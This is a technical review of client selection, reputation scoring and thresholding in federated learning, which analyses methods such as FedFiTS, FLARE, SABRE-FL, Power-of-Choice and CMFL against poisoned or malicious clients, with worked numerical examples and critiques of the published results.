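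Clients in R2CFL lose trust faster than they gain it. After each complete training task, the server updates a client's long-term reputation, keeping less of the old value if the client scored below the average reputation. Suppose it keeps 90% of the old value after a good task and 60% after a bad one. A client with a reputation of 0.8 that scores 0.2 in a bad task drops to 0.56, and then needs 15 tasks with a score of 0.8 to get back to 0.75.

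Bouchiha and Blanc also delayed a backdoor attack until round 30 or 60 of 100. Their filter still caught at least 98% of malicious updates, but the share of honest updates it rejected rose from 0% with an immediate attack to 13% with the longest delay. With Multi-Krum alone, that share rose from 7% to 26%. They attribute the increases to attackers having more time to blend in. However, most of Multi-Krum's increase comes from its rejecting seven of 20 updates in every round. Before the attack, all seven are honest, so it rejects 35% of honest updates. Once six clients attack, it has to reject only one of the 14 honest updates, or 7%. For an attack that starts at round 60, the average is then 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 7% = 24%. The test mainly measures the filter, which caught attackers just as well without reputation.

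### Cold start and exploration

A reputation system has no information about new clients, a problem known as cold start. Rahmati and Rahmati give newcomers the maximum reputation of 1, which ranks them above established honest clients, who have slightly less. An attacker with a ruined reputation can therefore benefit by registering again. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) starts newcomers at zero, which removes this incentive but makes honest newcomers wait to build up a reputation. In its simulation of 500 training epochs, a client that switched from bad to good behaviour took until about epoch 360 to match the average good client, while one that switched from good to bad had fallen to the level of the bad clients by about epoch 260.

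Jia and colleagues start each client's reputation at 0.5 and also track uncertainty, which is 1 divided by the sum of the two counts. Uncertainty is 0.5 for a newcomer and falls towards 0.05 as evidence builds up, so the system can distinguish a newcomer from a client with a long, mixed record even if both have a reputation of 0.5. Clients with an uncertainty above 0.1 cannot take part in sensitive decisions, and new identities must wait 100 cycles before taking on some of these roles. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) instead uses a probation phase, in which the server observes clients before their reputations count.

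The four-pronged defence shortens the cold start by having every client train in the first ten rounds. With 50 clients, that means 500 local training runs, which is practical for hospitals but not for millions of phones. Without such a step, the cold start can be long. In the OpenCLAW-Nexus deployment, honest and unreliable clients separated clearly only after about 50 rounds, and until then reputation weighting performed about as well as FedAvg. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who first builds up a good reputation would delay detection further, and leave the analysis of such attackers to future work.

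The server has to keep exploring after the cold start. A client's reputation usually changes only when it trains, so if the server never picked clients at random, an honest client with a few unlucky early scores might never return. But exploration also lets attackers back in. Rahmati and Rahmati fill 14 of 20 places with the clients that have the highest reputations and draw the other six at random from the remaining 36. If ten of the 50 clients are malicious and all ten have low reputations, a round still includes 1.7 attackers on average, compared with four under random selection. The server therefore still has to filter updates or limit their influence.

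All of these methods also need clients that return, so they suit federations of hospitals or banks better than large populations of phones.

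## Thresholds: turning scores into a list of selected clients

The server needs a rule to turn reputations or single-round scores into a list of selected clients. It can use a fixed cutoff, set the cutoff relative to the round's average score, or remove the m clients with the worst scores. It can also use soft weighting, which reduces a doubtful client's influence without removing the client.

Suppose ten clients with datasets of equal size train in a round. Seven are ordinary honest clients and score 0.73 each. One honest client has unusual data and scores 0.38. Two clients have poisoned data and score 0.20 each. The average score is 0.589.

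| Rule | Clients it keeps | What the server must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.5 | The seven ordinary ones | How high honest clients score at every stage of training |
| Cutoff at the average, 0.589 | The seven ordinary ones | How far below average an honest client may fall |
| Remove the worst two | The seven ordinary ones and the unusual one | How many attackers are in the round |
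| Soft weighting: full weight from 0.5, none below 0.25 | The seven ordinary ones, and the unusual one at 76% weight | How high honest clients score, and how fast the weight should fall |

All four rules exclude the poisoned clients here, but whether they select the unusual client depends on settings the server fixed before it had any scores.

### Fixed cutoffs

A fixed cutoff is the simplest rule to apply and to check. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses one in the basic version of its method. Each client rescales its vector of parameters to a standard length before sending it. The server checks the length, adds the vectors up, and keeps each client whose cosine similarity to the sum reaches a published cutoff. It then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check that the server followed the rule without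 seeing any client's update. Proving that a value reaches a known cutoff takes little computation, whereas the median and Krum need sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove for a large model.

A fixed cutoff has to work in every round, although similarities may rise during training. If all ten clients in the example scored half as much early in training, a cutoff of 0.5 would select none of them.

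*FedTrident* (2026), a defence for vehicles that jointly train a classifier of road conditions, instead sets a fixed floor on a running rating. The server adds a fixed reward to a client's rating when it judges an update good, subtracts a fixed penalty when it judges one bad, and permanently blacklists clients whose rating falls below the floor. If the penalty is twice the reward, a client's rating tends to fall once the server rejects more than a third of its updates. The published formula also stops the rating from going below the floor, so taken literally it would never blacklist anyone. The rule makes sense only if clients are blacklisted when they reach the floor.

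### Cutoffs relative to the other scores

A second version of the method by Lesaignoux and colleagues sets the cutoff at the round's average similarity. If every score doubles or halves, the cutoff does too and the server selects the same clients, so the scale of the scores doesn't have to be known in advance.

A cutoff at the average removes at least one client in every round unless all scores are identical. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that a forced split into two groups could exclude up to half of the honest clients when nobody attacks. A cutoff at the average can exclude even more. For example, if nine honest clients score 0.80 and a tenth scores 0.90, the average is 0.81 and the server drops the nine.

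One remedy is to check first whether a split is needed. In *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), the server groups clients by the similarity of their models and excludes nobody if it finds a single group. If it finds more, it divides the clients into two groups and excludes the smaller one. The server doesn't need a cutoff or the number of attackers, but it must assume that attackers are the minority.

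The server can also measure scores against the best client. Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, start training with a probing round in which every client computes a utility:

utility = number of examples × root mean square length of the gradients

The server keeps clients whose utility is at least c times the highest utility and excludes the rest from all later rounds. Wilhelm and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients, six of which had images with added noise. Without the cutoff, Oort chose the noisy clients especially often because it favours clients with high loss. With a cutoff of c = 0.5, both Oort and random selection trained faster and reached higher accuracy.

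Wilhelm and colleagues say that choosing c in practice would require tests on a small, representative sample of the data. The formula also penalises small datasets. If two clients have equally long gradients but one has 400 examples and the other 1,000, the smaller client's utility is 40% of the larger one's. At c = 0.5, the server would exclude the smaller client throughout training, however clean its data.

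### Removing the worst m

A rule that removes the m worst clients uses only the order of the scores. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) relies on this to replace Krum's distances between full updates with distances between much smaller summaries. The summaries may distort the distances, but the server selects the same clients as long as the ranking does not change.

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) uses the rule against backdoors when clients adapt CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. The clients train only a prompt, a short set of vectors that CLIP reads along with the class names. An attacker adds a noise pattern, too faint for people to see, to some training images and labels them with a class of its choice. The pattern shifts each image's embedding, the vector CLIP converts the image into.

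1. Before training starts, the server trains a small detector on embeddings of images from a public dataset, some with a noise pattern and some without.
2. In each round, every client sends its trained prompt and the embeddings of its images.
3. The detector marks each embedding as clean or poisoned, and a client's score is the share marked as poisoned.
4. The server removes the m clients with the highest scores and averages the other prompts.

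Khan and colleagues chose this rule to avoid tuning a cutoff by hand. In their main tests, 25% of clients were malicious. The table shows how often the finished model assigned images carrying the pattern to the attacker's class. FLAME is an earlier defence that clusters updates, limits their length and adds noise.

| Dataset | No defence | Median | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
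| Pets | 16.3% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 28.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 79.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.3 points compared with no defence. The detector was not trained on any of these five datasets, so it must have learned something about the noise pattern rather than about particular images.

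The server has to know m, or at least an upper limit on it. Khan and colleagues also tested wrong values of m. The backdoor worked on 11.3% of the texture images when one attacker stayed in, and on 25.5% when four did. Removing one or two honest clients along with the attackers lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 2 points at most. Setting m too high was therefore safer than setting it too low in these tests, but that may not hold when each honest client has data that no other client has.

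Random selection makes m harder to set, because the number of attackers changes from round to round. In the earlier example, with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and ten selected per round, a round includes two attackers on average. A server that always removes two clients matches the true number in only 32% of rounds. In 36% of rounds it removes at least one honest client, and in the remaining 32% at least one attacker remains even if the ranking is perfect. With m = 4, only 2.5% of rounds have more attackers than the server removes, but on average it discards two of the eight honest clients per round.

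Rules with a proof can be even stricter. Tijani and colleagues use a version of Multi-Krum that keeps n − 2f − 3 of n clients, where f is the assumed number of attackers. With n = 10 and f = 2, it keeps three clients, so it excludes at least five of the eight honest ones.

The ranking also has to be right, because the exact value of m matters little if honest clients rank among the worst. When Khan and colleagues gave clients very different mixes of classes, the backdoor on aircraft images worked 89.6% of the time with the defence and 81.3% without it.

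### Soft weighting

The server can avoid a yes-or-no decision by giving doubtful clients less weight, as FLTrust does with its trust scores. If it weighted the ten clients in proportion to their scores, the two poisoned ones would have 0.40 / 5.89 = 6.8% of the total weight instead of 20%. This weakens an attacker who can only poison data, but an attacker who makes up its update can offset the lower weight by sending a larger update. Soft weighting therefore also needs a limit on the length of updates.

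The formula also determines how much more weight the server gives to clients closer to the average. In a third version of their method, Lesaignoux and colleagues weight each accepted client by 1 / (1 − similarity). A similarity of 0.5 gives a weight of 2, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100, so the client closest to the average can count ten times as much as one slightly further away.

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine weights with a cutoff. The server compares each client's reputation R with a threshold Θ:

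- If R is at least Θ, the client gets full weight.
- If R is between Θ/2 and Θ, its weight is R/Θ.
- If R is below Θ/2, the server excludes it.

With Θ = 0.5, this gives the weights in the last row of the first table. A client's weight still jumps from zero to half the full weight at Θ/2. The algorithm that Younesi and colleagues list differs from this description, because it weights every accepted client by R times the size of its dataset.

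The threshold Θ also changes during training. It starts at 0.5, rises as the model converges and falls by half the share of clients that the server has just found suspicious. Younesi and colleagues lower it to avoid excluding too many clients during an attack, but this can let attackers back in. In the ten-client example, the two poisoned clients score exactly 0.20, below the exclusion limit of 0.25, so the suspicious share is 20%. Early in training, before convergence raises the threshold, Θ then drops to 0.4 and the exclusion limit to 0.20, so the poisoned clients re-enter with half weight.

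In tests on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients sending noise, the full method reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% when the server accepted or rejected clients outright instead of weighting them. The gap was between 8.2 and 8.7 points whether 5% or 30% of clients were malicious, which suggests that soft weighting helped mainly by keeping honest clients in, not by stopping attackers. Oddly, removing the noise that clients add to protect their privacy also lowered accuracy, from 85.1% to 83.3%, although such noise normally makes a model worse.

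FLARE has more settings than the other rules. Younesi and colleagues list nine, which cover the scores, the threshold and the reputations, and tuned them on a validation set made from 10% of the training data. A server in a real federation would need comparable data to tune them.

### FedFiTS: a score from loss and accuracy

Kahenga, Bagula and colleagues (2025), in *FedFiTS*, built a complete selection system around a cutoff relative to the average. They designed it with hospitals in mind. Its score combines the size of a client's dataset with how well the model performs on that client's data:

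score_k = α · q_k + (1 − α) · θ_k

Here q_k is client k's share of all training examples, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much this share counts. To compute θ_k, the client uses its own test data to evaluate both the global model it received and the model it has just trained. Each evaluation gives a point with loss on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. θ_k is the angle between the loss axis and the line from the origin to the midpoint of the two points. High accuracy and low loss give a large angle, up to π/2, or about 1.57.

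If GL and GA are the loss and accuracy of the global model and LL and LA those of the client's own model, the angle is

θ_k = arccos( (GL + LL) / √((GL + LL)² + (GA + LA)²) )

Kahenga and colleagues print the formula with a different denominator, √((GL + GA)² + (LL + LA)²), which mixes losses with accuracies. That can make the fraction larger than 1, which is impossible for a cosine. For example, if both models guess at random among ten classes, each has a loss of about 2.3 and an accuracy of 0.1, so the printed fraction is 4.6 / 3.39 = 1.36. The version above follows their description of the midpoint and always gives a valid angle.

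The angle θ_k measures the average performance of the client's model and the global model. Kahenga and colleagues instead interpret it as the gap between the two, with a larger angle meaning a smaller gap. If both models have a loss of 2 and an accuracy of 0.3, the angle is only 0.15 even though there is no gap.

The scores in the ten-client example come from this formula, with α = 0.5 and q_k = 0.1 for every client:

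| Clients | Global model: loss, accuracy | Own model: loss, accuracy | Midpoint | θ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary | 0.25, 0.91 | 0.15, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
| One with unusual data | 1.30, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Two with poisoned data | 3.40, 0.34 | 0.60, 0.90 | 2.00, 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The poisoned clients' own models do well because their test data has the same wrong labels as their training data. The global model does badly on those labels, which pulls the midpoint down. The same happens to a lesser degree with the honest client that has unusual data.

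### The FedFiTS threshold

The server selects every client whose score reaches

threshold = average score × (1 − β)

where β sets how far below average a client may fall. In the example, β = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.589 × 0.9 = 0.53. The server keeps the seven ordinary clients and drops the unusual one together with the poisoned ones. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.29, so the server keeps the unusual client and still drops the poisoned ones.

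Any β between about 0.36 and 0.65 separates the honest clients from the poisoned ones here. If the poisoned clients scored 0.35 instead of 0.20, the usable range would shrink to 0.39–0.43. If they scored higher than the unusual client, no value of β would work. The server can't determine which case applies because it can't identify which low scores come from honest clients.

The other setting, α, has less effect than the formula suggests because the two parts of the score are on different scales. Dataset shares add up to 1, so the average share is 0.01 with 100 clients, whereas angles go up to 1.57. At α = 0.5, a client with ten times the average amount of data gains only 0.045 in score, the same as it would gain from a 0.09 increase in its angle. Dataset size has a large effect only when α is close to 1.

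This also undermines an optional feature that adjusts α automatically by setting it to the fraction of clients whose q_k is larger than θ_k. With 100 equal clients, a client counts toward that fraction only if its angle is below 0.01, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. In practice, α will almost always be zero and the score will ignore dataset size. Kahenga and colleagues wanted to avoid a zero α because it excludes every poorly performing client, whatever its dataset size.

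### Slots: one team for several rounds

Scoring every client in every round would require every client to train. FedFiTS reduces this work by keeping the same selected team for a slot of several rounds.

1. In the first round, every available client trains, and the server averages all their models.
2. In the second round, every client trains again and computes its angle. The server calculates the scores and the threshold, and averages only the models of the clients it selects.
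3. In the following rounds, only this team trains.
4. After each round, the server adds up the team's angles. If the sum has fallen for a set number of rounds in a row, the slot ends early. Otherwise it ends after a fixed maximum number of rounds.
5. In the next round, every client trains again and the server picks a new team.

The threshold filters updates in the round when the server picks a team, and it also determines which clients train for the rest of the slot. Suppose 100 clients are available, the server selects 60, and slots last five rounds. Each slot then takes 100 + 4 × 60 = 340 local training runs instead of 500. However, the server can't reassess or readmit a client it left out until the slot ends.

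The early stop can trigger unnecessarily because the server uses the sum of the angles, not their average. If a new selection drops the weakest of eight clients, the sum can fall even if the other seven all improve. The server counts this as a decline, and if one decline is enough to end a slot, it will recall all the clients.

### What the experiments show

Kahenga and colleagues tested FedFiTS on handwritten digits (MNIST, with 10,000 training images) and on chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The clients held non-IID data, and some poisoned their data or models. The digit test compared FedFiTS with FedAvg using all clients, and the X-ray test compared it with random selection and Power-of-Choice. The table shows the largest federation in each test.

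| Test | Attack | Baseline | FedFiTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 clients | No | 95.9% (FedAvg) | 98.9% |
| Digits, 200 clients | Yes | 93.2% (FedAvg) | 98.1% |
| X-rays, 156 clients | No | 94.6% (random selection) | 96.8% |
| X-rays, 156 clients | Yes | 91.3% (random selection) | 94.0% |

Power-of-Choice also reached 91.3% on the X-rays under attack. On the digits, FedFiTS led FedAvg by much less with ten clients, reaching 97.9% under attack compared with FedAvg's 97.3%.

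Much of FedFiTS's advantage over random selection appears even without an attack. On the X-rays, it was 2.2 points ahead without an attack and 2.7 points ahead with one. On the digits, it was 3.0 points ahead without an attack and 4.9 points ahead with one. Kahenga and colleagues don't report the share of malicious clients in these runs or the variation between repeated runs. The X-ray test set has 943 images, so a 2.7-point lead is about 25 images.

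The digit test also used one-round slots, so the server chose a new team every round. It tested the score and the threshold but not the longer slots.

In another experiment, some clients had compromised data and Kahenga and colleagues compared four settings:

| α | β | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | More compromised clients joined the team, and the model got worse |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Best convergence |
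| 0 | 0.01 | Only clients with good performance joined, whatever the size of their datasets |
| 1 | 0.01 | The same clients with large datasets joined again and again |

Here β = 0.1 was better than 0.5, the opposite of the ten-client example. A loose threshold helps when the clients just below average are honest and hurts when they are compromised, so the best β for one federation may be a poor choice for another. At α = 1, the score is the client's dataset share, which gives no protection against an attacker that has a lot of data or overstates how much it has.

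Kahenga and colleagues also argue that their method, FedFiTS, is fairer to small clients because more clients take part at least once. They report participation of 45% for FedAvg, 52% for Power-of-Choice, 65% for FedFiTS with β = 0.5 and 78% with β = 0.1. These figures are weak evidence of fairness because they are hard to explain. FedAvg used all clients in the digit test, so its participation should be 100%. Even if it sampled only a tenth of the clients per round, it would pass 45% after about six rounds. FedFiTS should also reach 100%, because every client trains in its first round. The threshold is looser with β = 0.5 than with β = 0.1, so it should let more clients in, but the reported participation is lower.

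### The error that selection leaves behind

Kahenga and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model remains from a point where training can no longer improve it. The smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds is at most

2(F(w₀) − F*) / (ηT) + 2(c₁σ² + c₂ζ² + c₃R)

F(w₀) is the loss at the start, F* is the lowest possible loss, η is the server's step size, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. As before, σ² is the noise in the clients' training steps and ζ² is the disagreement between clients. R is the sum of four squared errors from selecting clients, combining their updates, training locally for several steps, and keeping the same team for a whole slot.

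The first term shrinks to zero as training goes on, but the second doesn't. The selection error in R is the distance between the average gradient of the selected clients and that of all clients. Suppose the model has one parameter, the seven ordinary clients each have a gradient of 1, and the honest client with unusual data has a gradient of −2. The average over these eight is 5/8 = 0.625. If the server drops the unusual client, the average rises to 1, and the selection error is 0.375. If the threshold drops the same client in every slot, more rounds won't remove this error.

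The proof assumes that the selection error is bounded and doesn't derive the bound from α or β, so the server can't use it to set them. It also assumes that every client always has some chance of being selected. Kahenga and colleagues say that participation quotas and exploration guarantee this, but the algorithm they list contains neither. A client that always scores below the threshold is included in the average only in the first round. Since F covers all clients, the formula also counts removing a poisoned client as a selection error, so it describes the harm from selection but not its benefit against attackers.

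### Scores that clients compute themselves

In FedFiTS, each client calculates its own angle and sends it to the server, which has no test data to check it with. A malicious client can train honestly, report a good angle and then send a harmful update. It can also lie about the angle. If one of the two poisoned clients in the example reports 100, its score is 50.05 and the average score rises to 5.57. With β = 0.1, the threshold becomes 5.02 and the server selects only that client. The server can prevent this by rejecting any angle above 1.57, the largest possible value, but an attacker that reports 1.57 still gets a score of 0.835, the highest in the round.

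*FedSelect-ME* (Vatani and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) includes a partial check for a system where several local servers each manage a group of hospitals. Each client reports its utility, which measures how far its training moved the model. The local server computes this value itself from the model it received, rescales both values with U / (1 + U), and excludes the client if they differ by more than a preset threshold. It then selects the k clients with the highest scores, which also reflect energy use and how sensitive the data is.

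The check needs its own fixed cutoff, and the rescaling makes it weaker for large values. A client that reports 4 when the server finds 1.5 has a mismatch of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it reports 40 when the server finds 15, the exaggeration is proportionally the same, but the mismatch is only 0.04. The check detects only false reports, so a client that sends a large harmful update and reports its size truthfully passes, and its large utility raises its rank. The method also can't verify an angle like the one in FedFiTS, because the angle depends on test data only the client has.

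Kahenga and colleagues leave backdoor attacks to future work. Their score, like others based on a model's performance, is unlikely to stop a backdoor, even if every client reports truthfully.

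## Why stricter filtering slows or biases training

A strict filter can slow training or bias the model even when nobody attacks. A model has most to learn from high-loss clients, whose data it still predicts badly. Clients with mislabelled data also have a high loss, because correct predictions count as errors there. Filtering out high-loss clients therefore removes some of the most useful honest ones, while favouring high-loss clients speeds up training but selects more poisoned clients.

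Loss is also an unreliable sign of bad data. According to *FedRG* (2026), a method for training with mislabelled data, networks eventually memorise wrong labels, so the loss on those examples falls. Difficult examples with correct labels often keep a high loss.

The two hospitals from the start of the report illustrate the drawbacks of selecting in either direction. Hospital A holds 75% of the records and has the loss (w − 1)². Hospital B holds 25% and has the loss (w − 5)². Suppose the model starts at w = 0, one hospital trains per round, and the steps are small and shrink over time.

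| Which hospital trains | Initial pull on the model | Where the model settles | Global loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in proportion to data | 4 on average | w = 2 | 3 |
| Always the one with the higher loss | 10 | w = 3 | 4 |
| Always the one with the lower loss | 2 | w = 1 | 4 |

With the high-loss rule, training starts 2.5 times as fast as with random selection. B pulls w up to 3, but beyond that A has the higher loss and pulls it back. With the low-loss rule, training starts half as fast as with random selection, and B never trains. FedGreed, from Kritharakis and colleagues, also selects for low loss, though the server measures the loss on its own data.

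### Selection skew

Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, worked out how such preferences affect training speed and the final model. They start from a client's excess loss, F_k(w) − F_k*, where F_k* is the lowest loss that any model could reach on that client's data. The selection skew is

ρ = (average excess loss of the selected clients) / (weighted average excess loss of all clients)

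Selecting clients at random in proportion to dataset size gives ρ = 1 on average. Favoring high-loss clients usually raises ρ above 1, and favoring low-loss clients lowers it below 1.

Each hospital's minimum loss is zero, so its excess loss equals its loss. At w = 0, the loss is 1 for A and 25 for B, and the weighted average is 7. Selecting B gives a skew of ρ = 25/7 ≈ 3.6, and selecting A gives 1/7 ≈ 0.14. With the high-loss rule, ρ falls to 3 at w = 2 and to 1 at w = 3, where the two losses are equal.

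A server can ask a client for its loss but not its excess loss, because nobody knows in advance the lowest loss the model can reach on that client's data. Suppose a client has random labels from ten classes and a loss of 2.5. A small model that can't memorise the labels might never get below 2.3, the loss of random guessing. This client could have the highest loss in the federation but an excess loss of only 0.2, so selecting it would barely increase the skew or speed up training.

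### The theorem

Cho and colleagues prove that after T training steps, the expected gap between the model's global loss and the lowest possible one is at most

(A/ρ_min + B) / (T + 4L/μ) + (8L/3μ) · Γ · (ρ_max/ρ_min − 1)

T counts the clients' local steps, not rounds. L and μ are upper and lower limits on how sharply the clients' losses curve. Γ is the disagreement between clients that Li and colleagues defined, which is 3 for the two hospitals. ρ_min is the smallest skew that the selection rule can produce at any model, and ρ_max is the largest skew it can produce at the best model, w*. The other two quantities are

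A = 4L(32E²G² + σ²/m) / (3μ²)

B = 8L²Γ/μ² + 2L² · ‖w(0) − w*‖² / μ

As before, E is the number of local steps per round, m is the number of selected clients, and σ² is the noise in their steps. G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of their gradients.

The first term of the bound shrinks to zero as T grows. Cho and colleagues summarise its rate as 1/(T·ρ), but ρ_min divides only A, so the skew affects convergence speed less when B is large. The table leaves out the lasting bias and the constant 4L/μ.

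| ρ_min | Speed term, A/ρ_min | Steps needed compared with random selection, if A = B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2A | 150% |
| 1 | A | 100% |
| 2 | A/2 | 75% |

If A were much larger than B, a skew of 0.5 would double the number of steps and a skew of 2 would halve it.

The second term is a lasting bias that more training can't remove. It depends on how much the skew varies across models, not on how large it is. If the selected clients' excess loss were exactly twice the average at every model, the same model would minimize both their loss and everyone's, so there would be no bias. Random selection has ρ_max = ρ_min = 1, so its bias is zero. For the hospitals, L = μ, so the bias is at most 8 · (ρ_max/ρ_min − 1). A ratio of 1.1 would allow a lasting error of up to 0.8.

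The bias is also proportional to Γ, which is close to zero for large IID datasets. This fits the earlier loss-clustering tests on IID data, where dropping honest clients barely lowered accuracy. Malicious clients that get past a filter also cause a lasting error, which grows with the disagreement between honest clients. Filtering therefore reduces the error from malicious clients but introduces bias, and both are largest when clients' data differs most.

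The theorem has three limits:

- It assumes that every client's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks.
- Its worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful. At w = 2, the high-loss rule selects B. The definition of ρ_min then evaluates B's excess loss at every possible model, including w = 5, where it is zero. This makes ρ_min zero and the bound infinite, although the rule works reasonably well in the example. Cho and colleagues call the bound conservative and note that the actual speed depends on the skew at the models that training reaches.
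- Like the bound for FedFiTS, it treats every client's data as part of the goal, so it includes no benefit from removing a poisoned client.

Newer analyses treat the bias as a separate quantity. *Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning* (2026) bounds the average squared gradient, with separate terms for a selection rule's bias and its randomness. A deterministic rule removes the randomness term but can still be biased. In *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026), the bias shrinks as training proceeds, and its contribution to the error then falls roughly as log R / R over R rounds. This suggests that a server could favour useful clients early and select more evenly later.

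### Power-of-Choice

Cho and colleagues designed Power-of-Choice, the polling method described earlier, to speed up training without asking every client for its loss. The server polls d candidates, favouring clients with larger datasets, and trains the m with the highest losses. When d = m, this is random selection. A larger d skews selection further towards high-loss clients, which speeds up training but increases the risk of bias. Two variants reduce the extra work of polling. In one, candidates estimate their loss from a single small batch. In the other, the server reuses the loss each client reported when it last trained, and treats clients that have never trained as having infinite loss.

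The main test used Fashion-MNIST, split very unevenly among 100 clients.

| Selection | Clients trained per round | Rounds to 60% accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 172 | 71.2% |
| Random | 3 | 234 | 64.9% |
| Power-of-Choice, d = 6 | 3 | 89 | 76.5% |
| Loss from one small batch, d = 6 | 3 | 80 | 76.6% |
| Loss from last training, d = 50 | 3 | 98 | 76.6% |

With three clients per round, Power-of-Choice reached 60% accuracy in 2.6 times fewer rounds than random selection and was 11.6 points more accurate. Each round took 0.48 seconds to compute instead of 0.36, but the total computing time to reach 60% still fell by about half. The headline gain of "up to 3×" comes from a simpler model on synthetic data, where Power-of-Choice also settled at a slightly higher loss. The gain was smaller in Lakas and Ferrag's tests on network traffic.

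Larger pools of candidates, which skew selection more, gave higher accuracy when the clients' data differed moderately, but a pool of six did better than larger ones when the data differed strongly, as the theorem's bias term would suggest.

*Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2022) added a variant that starts with a large pool of clients and gradually shrinks it until d = m. In simulations with quadratic losses, this variant trained nearly as fast as the version that polls every client and reached the same minimum as random selection.

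None of these experiments included attackers. Suppose 20 of 100 clients have poisoned data and always report the highest losses, and ten clients train per round. With random selection, two of the ten are poisoned on average. If the server polls 20 random candidates and selects the ten with the highest losses, the average rises to four. With 30 candidates it rises to six, so the preference for high losses that speeds up training would also give poisoned clients a majority.

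Favouring other kinds of useful clients creates a similar vulnerability. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) describes a server that adds clients whose labels balance those of the clients already selected. Clients report their own distance from the desired balance, so a malicious client can get selected often by reporting a falsely small distance.

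### One score used in both directions

In *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee*, Che, Li and colleagues (2021) used a single score to test both selecting high-scoring updates and selecting low-scoring ones. Their system, CMFL, replaces the server with a changing committee of clients.

1. The committee members and a random group of other clients train the current model.
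2. Each client in the random group sends its update to every committee member.
3. The committee scores each update by its similarity to the members' own updates.
4. The committee accepts a fixed share of the updates and averages them.
5. The clients whose scores ranked near the middle form the next committee.

The score is the inverse of the mean squared distance to the C committee members' updates:

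score_k = 1 / [ (1/C) · Σ ‖Δ_k − Δ_c‖² ]

Suppose the model has one parameter and two committee members have updates of 0.9 and 1.1. A client that sends 1.2 has a mean squared distance of 0.05 and scores 20. A client that sends 3 has a mean squared distance of 4.01 and scores 0.25. Che and colleagues avoid electing the lowest-scoring clients, who may be malicious. They also avoid the highest-scoring ones, because the first committee's direction would then determine the direction of every later committee.

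The committee can accept either the most similar updates or the least similar ones. Che and colleagues used three datasets whose clients naturally differ: handwriting from 3,550 people (FEMNIST), tweets from 772 accounts (Sentiment140) and lines from 143 Shakespeare roles. In each round, 10% of clients were active, 40% of those formed the committee, and the committee accepted 40% of the other active clients' updates. On FEMNIST, that means about 142 committee members and 85 accepted updates from the 213 other active clients. On Shakespeare, the committee accepts only about three updates.

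Che and colleagues report their results as curves rather than numbers. When there were no attackers, accepting the least similar updates gave the fastest training and the best model, followed by averaging all updates, then accepting the most similar ones. When only the most similar updates were accepted, many clients never had an update accepted, so the model learned from only part of the data. Accepting the least similar updates left out far fewer clients and more often included updates from clients on whose data the model did badly.

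Che and colleagues explain the slowdown with an adapted version of a theorem by Cho and colleagues. Clients that resemble the majority tend to have a low loss, so accepting them lowers the selection skew and slows training.

With 10% of clients malicious, the ranking reversed. Accepting the most similar updates gave the fastest training and the highest accuracy, ahead of Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Accepting the least similar updates performed as badly as plain averaging.

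The attacks were simple, however, so the tests are weak evidence about attackers who design their updates carefully. Malicious clients multiplied each entry of their update by a random factor between 0.5 and 1, sent only zeros, or reversed their update. If the honest updates agreed, these attacks would shrink a plain average by about 2.5%, 10% and 20% respectively without changing its direction, so it is hard to explain why plain averaging did so badly.

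The score can favour an update of zeros over an honest one. If an honest update and a committee member's update both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, their squared distance is 1.2. An update of zeros is closer to the committee member's update, at a squared distance of 1.

### When the settings are too loose

Che and colleagues also varied the share of active clients on the committee, the share of updates accepted and the share of malicious clients, each from 10% to 50%. The malicious clients reversed their updates. A larger committee and a higher acceptance rate both helped up to a point, beyond which they saw a "cliff-like decline" in the model's performance.

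The two proposed explanations are that the committee accepts so many updates that malicious ones get in, and that malicious clients gain too much influence on the committee. The second probably matters more here. In every run, at most half of the updates were accepted and at most half of the clients were malicious, so a correct ranking would have kept out nearly every attacker. But when enough committee members are malicious, their own updates become the standard for scoring, and other attackers score higher than honest clients.

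A few malicious committee members improved the model. Che and colleagues explain that these members gave honest clients almost equal, extreme scores, so selection among those clients became nearly random. Attackers still scored much lower. This fits the no-attack results, in which selecting honest clients by similarity was worse than not selecting.

The committee also increases communication. In a speed test with 43 committee members and 65 other clients, each round required 65 × 43 = 2,795 uploads instead of 65. CMFL took longer than ordinary federated learning, except on the tweet data at the fastest connection speed.

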